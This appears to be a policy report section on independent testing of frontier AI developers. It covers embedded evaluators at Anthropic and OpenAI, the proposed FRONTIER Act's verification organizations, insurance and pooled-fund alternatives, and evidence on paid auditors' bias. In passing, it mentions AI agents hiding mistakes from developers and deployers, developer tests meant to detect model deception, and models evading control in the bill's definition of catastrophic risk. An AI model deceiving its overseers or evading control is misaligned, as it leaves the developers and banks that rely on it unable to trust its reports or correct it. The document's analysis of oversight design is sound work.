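This is a good answer to the worry about friends evaluating friends, as long as the evidence is published. Cotra considers METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack fairly successful in this respect, even though METR did not share its prompts or code. The November report on Anthropic is a harder case. METR described the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to rely on its judgment of that evidence, much of which METR acknowledges had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator's independence matters more when it can publish less of its evidence.

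Apollo argues that an outsider can review sensitive details of a training run and report only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without revealing anything useful to competitors. For some questions, this may be the only practical option. It works much better if a second evaluator, with different funders and personal ties, independently reviews the same evidence.

As the title of a Brookings piece puts it, access is not evidence. An evaluator can spend months in a developer's offices and still produce nothing that helps an outsider judge the risk. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point about Anthropic's program, saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

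### What critics found missing at OpenAI

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI had said the pilots fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible, but it did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire had turned it down. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

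Much of the criticism concerns assessors' limited contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators "find your blind spots". Losing that help probably matters most, because evaluators won't request documents about a problem they don't know exists.

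Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a fair reason for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But OpenAI can also withhold confirmation of something true. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

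OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that gives assessors broader access, but they have not settled the details. A first pilot may well need tight limits. The assessors' final reports should make it easier to judge whether these limits protected secrets or prevented awkward questions.

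### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

A month before the pilots, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

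The researchers dispute this. Korbak says that the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They say they followed the working norms of the time and deny leaking to the press. They also fear that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that if people can be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, nobody at the company knows what is allowed.

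Both accounts could be partly true, since people can break a written rule that their colleagues have long ignored. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the messages and the policy. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by an advocate for AI whistleblowers, treats the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous, which overstates the case if OpenAI's account is right.

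Whoever is right, embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them what the documents leave out, and employees who fear for their jobs will tell them less. OpenAI's list of approved contacts could help, because it gives those on it clear permission to talk, but it also lets the company know who talked. The open letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation but not for protecting the employees who speak to them.

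The case also shows how small this field is. Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Wang came from the UK AI Security Institute. Such moves spread expertise, but an evaluator may end up judging a former colleague's work. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

### What a deployer can learn

Embedded evaluators' reports may show a bank whether its AI supplier's safety claims hold up under outside scrutiny and whether the supplier's own tests would detect deception. This matters most if the bank plans to let an AI agent act for it, for example by moving money or changing customer records. An agent that hides its mistakes from its developer might also hide them from the bank. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests often missed deception, a bank using OpenAI's models would have good reason to keep a separate log of what its agent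 does and to require human approval for large payments.

Transluce's report may be more useful to deployers than the others, because it will cover only released models. A finding about a training run or an internal prototype may not apply to the version the bank licenses. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. The bank should therefore check which version the evaluators examined and ask the developer what has changed since. It should also look for any statement that redactions affected the conclusions.

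None of this work will show whether the bank's chatbot quotes the right overdraft fee. The bank also can't assume that a developer with good internal monitoring is monitoring the bank's agent, which may run on other computers and use tools the developer has never seen.

The bank could still borrow the method by giving an outside tester a desk in its customer service department for a few weeks, with access to complaints, the chatbot's logs and the staff who correct its answers. The tester might discover that employees approve the chatbot's drafts without reading them, which no set of test prompts would show. The bank should let staff talk to the tester without a manager's permission, and agree in advance that the tester's unedited report will go to its board.

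## Proposals for who should license, choose and pay the testers

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI developer at its invitation, and the developer can dismiss them. Some lawmakers, researchers and AI companies want to take at least some of this control away from developers. Most of their proposals concern frontier models and catastrophic risk, and would change little about how, for example, a bank tests its chatbot.

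Government could license private testers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and require developers to hire them. It could instead make developers buy liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the developers. Developers could also fund a single government-backed testing body, or pay into a fund that chooses and pays several testers.

The table's column on licensed verifiers follows the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives. The column on an industry body describes one that would work like FINRA, which American brokerages fund and the federal securities regulator supervises.

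| | Licensed verifiers | Compulsory insurance | Industry-funded body | Pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety goal? | Congress and the Commerce Department | Lawmakers, through liability rules; insurers add conditions | The body, with government approval | Not settled; the fund approves test methods |
| Who licenses the tester? | Commerce Department | Nobody; the state licenses the insurer | Government recognizes the body | The fund sets entry requirements |
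| Who selects the tester? | The developer, from licensed firms | The insurer | The body | The fund |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer, through its premium | All developers, through fees | All contributing developers |
| Who can dismiss the tester? | The developer; Commerce can revoke the license | The insurer, though the developer can change insurers | The body | The fund, which also rotates testers |
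| What does a pass bring? | Compliance with the law, but no shield from lawsuits | Cover, perhaps at a lower price | Whatever legal force government gives it | A more credible report, and perhaps cheaper insurance |

Developers provide most of the money in all four proposals, but the proposals differ in how easily one developer can use its money to reward or punish a particular tester.

### The idea of licensed verifiers

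In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Government would set the objectives, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways to meet them. Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

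Supporters argue that lawmakers understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. A private verifier can hire specialists and change its methods without waiting for Congress. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from government AI institutes to set up such firms.

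Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* separates three jobs: the company builds the system, government decides what counts as safe, and the IVO checks whether the system is safe enough. Fathom would make checks compulsory for catastrophic risks. For ordinary harm to people and property, it prefers a voluntary scheme, which companies would join for a market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance. It accepts that competition between IVOs suits the voluntary scheme better than the compulsory one. This is a significant concession because Fathom is the idea's main promoter and the FRONTIER Act relies on competition in a compulsory scheme.

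AI companies also support outside checks but disagree about how much power those checks should have. By Fathom's account, Anthropic wants government to be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. OpenAI would give government only an advisory role and let developers hire their own auditors. Fathom rates OpenAI's proposal the weakest of those it compared at separating developers from testers.

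### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. The bill followed their nearly 300-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to King, more than 200 state legislators had opposed that draft's limits on state AI laws.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their duties depend on revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

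| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by an IVO |

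King supports the bill but finds two gaps in these thresholds, both of which would be easy to fix. A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a research company with nothing to sell yet could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid an IVO. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller training runs just as dangerous.

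In the annual audit, an outside firm checks whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, although the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer could pass by following a mediocre framework, so the audit's usefulness depends largely on the minimum requirements the Commerce Department would set.

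The IVO's job is harder, because it has to judge whether a very large developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, both for models it releases and for those it uses only internally. Fathom wants IVOs to test models instead of reviewing paperwork, and believed that the June draft required this. The July bill is less clear. It requires an IVO to get its benchmarks and methods approved and lets it demand access to the developer's systems, but defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework and practices. The department would have to settle in its rules how much testing that review must include.

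The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious act such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The developer must reduce this risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both.

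Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and had a 1% chance of causing a $4 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $40 billion, less than the benefits, so on a simple reading of the bill the model would pass. If the chance were 1.5%, the expected loss would be $60 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can measure such risks precisely enough to tell 1% from 1.5%, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree. An IVO that wanted to please its client could also choose the lower estimate, and others couldn't prove it false.

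At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate changes before the department sees it. The developer has 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether they are adequate. The department receives that judgment, and the public gets a summary and a redacted report. If officials think the redactions go too far, they can ask the department to review them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary arrangements with embedded evaluators don't include such a review.

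The department can also order an extra assessment to check whether an IVO's findings can be reproduced. This may be one of the bill's most valuable provisions.

### Emergencies, fines and the IVO's own risks

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an IVO that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO can't stop the model, but the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary can renew a final order after making a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order.

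Fines for breaking the rules on IVOs go up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one that lasts a year. That is about a fifth of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as very large, but less than 1% for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Violating an emergency order can cost $10 million a day.

These fines apply to a very large developer that doesn't hire an IVO, denies it access, omits a report or misleads the department. The bill sets no specific fine for rejecting an IVO's recommendations. A developer could describe inadequate fixes, receive a critical opinion from its IVO and continue anyway, unless the department's rules required corrective action or the danger was serious enough for an emergency order. Bad publicity might still persuade the developer to address the problems.

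An IVO can lose its license if the models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems in writing, though it may also encourage them to write long lists of recommendations mainly to protect themselves.

The bill would shield licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue an IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused the harm. Without some protection, a firm with a few dozen staff might refuse work that could lead to a billion-dollar claim. But victims could recover nothing from an IVO that was merely careless, although it would risk its license and reputation.

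The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs. It would count the licensed firms, assess whether they have enough capacity, identify threats to their independence from the AI industry and recommend changes. The reports could reveal that IVOs were serving the industry's interests, but Congress or the Commerce Department would still have to act on the findings.

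### Where the bill stands

Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes the auditing of frontier AI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases. Fathom called it the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification of frontier AI. Both groups have long wanted a larger role for outside auditors.

Support for the bill has not yet led to a vote. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees on July 23, and it was still pending there in September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, had pressed for a committee session that month to amend the bill with new language on containing AI systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts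 to fast-track two other binding AI safety bills in September.

Details of the July bill may change. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a competing framework in October that proposes a federal role in testing. Three House members outlined another competing bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day as Trahan's update. It would also bring in outsiders to check developers' work and allow emergency action against dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release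 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The two House proposals differ most clearly on state law. The SAFE AI Act would set a minimum that states could exceed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. A single national rule would keep developers from facing conflicting audits, but if the federal system licensed weak IVOs, states could not require stronger ones.

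### What three states have tried

Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law enacted in spring 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. The state sets the safety goals, companies choose whether to take part, and an IVO checks whether their products meet the goals. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a certificate would help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability.

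In April, Virginia ordered only a study of IVOs, but Fathom counts this as the first state legislation to advance the model. California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, failed this session. It would have given developers protection against lawsuits for harm if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general.

These measures offer very different rewards for passing. The larger the reward, the more a developer gains from finding a lenient IVO, so California's liability shield would have needed the strictest rules on who chose the certifier. Connecticut's partial protection is a safer way to test whether certification works, because a court can still consider evidence that the IVO missed something.

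### Developers that choose their own IVO

The Institute for Law & AI objects that under all these frameworks, developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. An IVO that reported problems might lose the contract to a more lenient one. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest rules and license only IVOs that are independent of the AI industry. But a very large developer would still choose its IVO from the licensed firms, and the bill's verification section has no rule on when the developer may dismiss it.

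King replies that competition will improve the IVOs' work, since no developer wants a verifier that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. This is probably true of speed and price, but it is less convincing about strictness, because a developer doesn't necessarily benefit from an IVO that is better at finding reasons to delay a profitable model. King's other argument, that an IVO could lose its license for biased or shoddy work, is stronger.

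The threat of losing its license is a stronger deterrent for an IVO with more clients. Suppose an IVO has three clients that each pay $20 million a year, and one will leave if it receives a critical report. A strict IVO loses $20 million. A lenient one loses all $60 million if the department catches it and revokes its license, so leniency is more profitable whenever the chance of that is below one in three. With six such clients, the chance would have to be below one in six. An IVO with a single client would lose the same amount whether it lost the client or its license, so it has no financial reason to be strict.

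Very few companies may qualify as very large frontier developers, which would leave many IVOs with only one or two clients. Professional pride and other work would keep some IVOs honest, but the department would still need to order back-checks often, and it shouldn't let an IVO depend on one client for most of its income. Field experiments on auditors' pay give some evidence of how strongly such incentives affect reports.

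Letting the developer choose can produce lenient results even if every IVO is honest, so a ban on bribes or bonuses would not solve the problem. Suppose five IVOs each have a 30% chance of approving a borderline developer, because they weigh uncertain evidence differently. If the developer could sound out all five and hire the most favorable, it would have an 83% chance of finding at least one that would approve it (1 minus 0.7 to the power of 5). The real figure would be lower, since IVOs that see the same evidence tend to agree.

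The simplest remedy is for the Commerce Department to assign the IVO, set the length of its contract and require a good reason for ending it early. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay fees to cover the cost of a federal register of such companies. The department could collect the IVOs' pay in much the same way, so that developers would still pay for the testing without choosing the tester.

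If the government chose each company's IVO, an administration friendly to the industry could assign lenient ones, and an administration with a grudge against a company could assign it a hostile one. Choosing at random from the qualified IVOs would reduce both risks. It would also preserve some of the competition that King values, because firms would still compete to qualify and to keep their licenses.

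King reports that Charlie Bullock, also of the Institute for Law & AI, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". People can support the bill and still want to change who chooses the IVO.

### Compulsory liability insurance

The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to carry liability insurance. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act loses little money if it approves a dangerous model, but an insurer that underestimates the danger may have to pay for the damage. Insurers therefore have reason to inspect developers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would risk losing money.

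This is an advantage over licensed verifiers, and insurance would probably work well for harms that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. AIUC already uses insurance in this way for AI agents.

For catastrophic risks, insurers have far less information. If six developers had each run frontier models for five years without a catastrophe, the record would cover 30 developer-years. The usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials would then give an upper limit of about 10% a year for each developer. The true annual risk could be one in ten or one in a million, so a premium based on this record could be wrong by a factor of many thousands. The older models in the record may also be poor guides to newer ones. Insurers would have to rely on tests and expert judgment, so they would need the same scarce specialists as everyone else.

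Disasters can also cost more than any insurer could pay. Suppose the law required $5 billion of cover, and a developer had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. Society's expected loss would be $100 million a year, but the insurer's would be only $5 million. An inspection that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society and $2.5 million to the insurer. An insurer that considered only its own losses would refuse to pay $10 million for that inspection, even though the benefit to society would exceed the price.

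Raising the required cover would narrow this gap until insurers refused to offer it. Compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban on frontier development, unless government covered the largest losses. A single fault could also affect several developers at once, for example if attackers found a method that worked on all their models. Insurers normally spread large losses across many separate risks, which wouldn't help much here.

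The Price-Anderson Act, which covers liability for American nuclear accidents, offers a partial solution. Reactor operators buy private insurance up to a limit, all of them contribute to losses above it, and the law caps their total liability. If AI developers had to share one another's losses, each would have a reason to care about its competitors' safety. Taxpayers or victims would still bear the losses above the cap.

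Insurance therefore works best as an addition to required testing. If insurers were allowed to see an IVO's full report and set premiums accordingly, developers would have a financial reason to make the recommended fixes. This would help fill the FRONTIER Act's gap on developers that ignore recommendations.

### An industry body with government backing

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that industry fund a government-backed body. Google DeepMind would be one of the companies the body examined, so it has an obvious interest in how the body works.

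A single body would solve some problems that a market of IVOs creates. A developer couldn't shop around for a lenient tester, and the body could compare companies because it would see everyone's results. It could also build one secure facility and keep a permanent staff of specialists, while small IVOs might compete for the same few people.

But the developers would share an interest in easy tests. They might also agree on expensive requirements that kept smaller competitors out. And if the only tester had a blind spot, every model would go to market with the same weakness. A separate government institute could reduce this last problem by rechecking some of the results.

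The value of government backing would depend on its terms. In American finance, most brokerages that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, so they can't simply leave after a bad inspection, and the securities regulator has to approve most of FINRA's rules. If companies could leave an AI body or ignore its findings, it would offer little more than the voluntary accord that six of them signed in September. Government backing should at least mean compulsory membership, fees that members can't withhold after an unwelcome finding, and a board on which developers don't have a majority.

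### A fund that chooses and pays the testers

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press, inspired by Germany's TÜV inspection companies. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. That association grew into today's system of vehicle and product inspections.

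Leading AI companies would pay into the fund in proportion to their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a rate of 0.05%, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. This is close to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would select and pay the assessors. It would set requirements for their experience and security, and approve their methods. An assessor that worked with a single AI company would have to rotate after a set period, much as auditors of listed companies do in the UK. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

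The fund would address the problem of developers hiring their own testers. A developer could not drop an assessor for publishing an unwelcome finding unless the fund agreed. The fund could also pay a second assessor to check important results, which an individual developer has little reason to do.

TÜV is an imperfect model for paying inspectors through a fund, because the boiler owners paid for their own inspection association and manufacturers today generally choose which certification company to hire. Its history is good evidence that industries can create inspectors before government forces them to, but not that inspectors paid by a fund stay strict.

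A voluntary fund would also have trouble punishing developers. If a developer stopped contributing after a bad report, the fund would have less money and no legal power to demand access. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund and provide its initial money, but the Forum represents the developers that the fund would assess. Contributions should become compulsory once the fund is running, and the Forum should have no say over individual appointments.

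The fund would combine well with the FRONTIER Act, which provides for licenses, access, published reports and penalties. The fund would add a better way to choose and pay the IVOs. According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy framework already includes licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

### Finding enough independent testers

All of these arrangements need people who can test frontier models. METR assigned six people to Anthropic. Teams of that size at six developers would require 36 specialists, about as many people as METR employs. Adding a second team at each company for back-checks would double that number. METR's team also examines only selected questions, whereas an IVO would have to assess a developer's whole approach to catastrophic risk.

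Many of the people with the right skills have worked for AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees may hold shares in their old company that they can't yet sell. Others may hope to join a company they are assessing. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to be technically qualified and independent of the AI industry, but stricter independence rules would leave fewer technically qualified people eligible.

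The law could handle some of these ties without excluding everyone who has them. A former OpenAI engineer who still owned OpenAI shares could assess another developer, although a harsh report on a competitor might benefit OpenAI. Assessors could sell their shares when the rules allow, and agree not to join a company for a year or two after assessing it. The FRONTIER Act also lets IVOs subcontract specialized work, so a small group of virologists could test models for several IVOs.

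Government could train more people. The June draft of the bill would have authorized $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029 for CAISI, the federal center for AI standards and testing. The July bill doesn't give CAISI this role, but King still wants Congress to invest heavily in it. CAISI could develop shared methods and train specialists who later join IVOs, but private employers might hire them faster than CAISI could train new ones.

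The shortage also creates legal loopholes, such as the exception in the EU's code of practice for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would give very large developers at least a year to hire an IVO, starting when the Commerce Department licensed the first one with room for a client. If no qualified firm applied for a license, the duty to hire one would never begin. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the department met its deadlines, the first compulsory assessments would probably not start before 2028.

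Both laws should treat the shortage of evaluators as temporary. A developer that can't find one could, for example, pay what the assessment would have cost into a fund for training new evaluators. It would then have no financial reason to search half-heartedly.

### Rules for deployers

An insurer's AI claims assistant could wrongly reject thousands of claims and still fall far short of the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe. The bill lets states regulate how companies deploy and use AI, and it preserves general laws, protections for minors and states' rules for their own purchases. Consumer, insurance, banking and employment law would therefore still govern most applications.

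Connecticut's pilot may be more relevant to deployers, because its IVOs check products against goals that the state sets. But a bank that added its own instructions to a certified product would still need to test the result, as it would with a product graded by AILuminate.

If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model under federal verification, every chatbot that relied on it might have to stop the same day. A bank should therefore choose a backup model in advance and test its chatbot with it. The bank should also check the public version of its supplier's IVO report for any recommended fixes that the developer has not made.

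## Does the source of payment change what testers report?

Proposals to stop developers from choosing their own testers are based on the assumption that testers slant their findings to please whoever hires them. Defenders of paid testing reply that clients have no reason to buy a tester's reports if readers don't believe them, so a firm that wants to stay in business will report honestly even when the client dislikes the result. Critics answer that the client decides whether to hire the tester again, so a reputation for leniency may earn a tester more than a reputation for accuracy.

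The best evidence comes from pollution audits and bond ratings, where researchers could compare a paid report with a second assessment of the same thing. The evidence from AI mostly concerns frontier models, and it is clearer about who pays for testing than about how payment affects what testers report.

### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to commission a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The safeguards are strict on paper: the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm can lose its certificate for a false report. The threat of losing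 a license is also one of the FRONTIER Act's main safeguards against lenient IVOs.

In Gujarat, these safeguards did little good. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. So some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and chose 233 of them at random to follow new rules for two years. The other 240 formed a control group and went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

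- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
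- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit for suspended particulates, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks found 19%. A reading slightly under the limit presumably attracts less attention than a very low one.

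The gap was smaller for other pollutants but still large. This table gives approximate shares for all pollutants together, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates:

| | Readings over the limit, according to auditors | Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 16% | 44% | 29 points |
| Plants under the new rules | 33% | 39% | 5 points |

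The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors were not the reason, because audit firms that worked in both groups at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty control plants, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit.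 It seldom took its harshest measures against plants slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

### Which part of the package mattered

The experiment shows that the new rules as a whole changed what auditors reported. It can't show that the source of payment alone did so, because every plant under the new rules got random assignment, pooled pay and back-checks together. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

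Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform wouldn't work well on their own. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient ones would win more business, whoever paid the fee. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid too little, they would skip samples. This reasoning is convincing, and it counts against reforms that change only who pays the auditor.

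Pay for accuracy began a year after the other new rules, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay started, while the control group showed no such jump. The timing fits an effect of the pay, though something else could have changed at the same moment. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improve accuracy by themselves. Once the colleges began visiting control plants, auditors who had recently had a back-check reported more accurately there.

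Two years is a short time, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. They roughly estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

### What a good reputation was worth

The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence for the reputation argument. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms hired by plants in the control group. Fifteen tended to under-report, seven of them clearly. Accuracy varied widely, though, and a few firms were accurate.

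Accurate auditors survived in this market and may have earned more. Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 12% more than those at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. Clients of more accurate auditors also received about 22% fewer costly penalties, which is firmer evidence that accuracy had some value to them. The researchers attribute this to cleaner plants hiring honest auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide.

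If AI testing works the same way, a developer with a safe model will want a strict tester, and a developer with something to hide will want a lenient one. Reputation would then keep some testers honest without making the average report reliable. Readers would also need to know which testers were strict. The head of Gujarat's regulator said the board could tell good auditors from bad, but a bank reading its first AI test report probably couldn't.

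### Bond ratings before and after a change of payer

Investors use bond ratings to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, but its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

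When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's had rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it expected a larger fee or because the issuer had more need of a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised its other ratings too.

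The study covered bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. In a summary of it, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. In 1974, a rise of that size saved an average issuer about $51,000 a year in interest.

This comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the source of payment, but S&P chose when to switch, so the comparison isn't random. It also has no equivalent of a back-check. Ratings went up after the switch, but the earlier investor-paid ratings might have been too harsh. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that issuer-paid ratings give investors a stronger and less biased signal. It notes that even among the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked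 those securities in roughly the right order, but not that the grades were right, since an agency that rated everything one category too high would produce the same order. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* takes a harsher view of the same period, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. It warns that AI companies could shop for evaluators in the same way.

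The rise in bond ratings was modest compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One likely reason is that Moody's and S&P were large, well-known firms with a lot to lose, and investors read their ratings closely. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have a stronger reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them, but doubt that this is enough without oversight. Frontier testing is somewhat like the ratings market, since a handful of known testers publish reports for an expert audience. Application testing is more like Gujarat, because many small firms compete for work and their reports usually stay private. Payment may therefore distort tests of chatbots more than tests of frontier models, even though most of the public argument is about frontier models.

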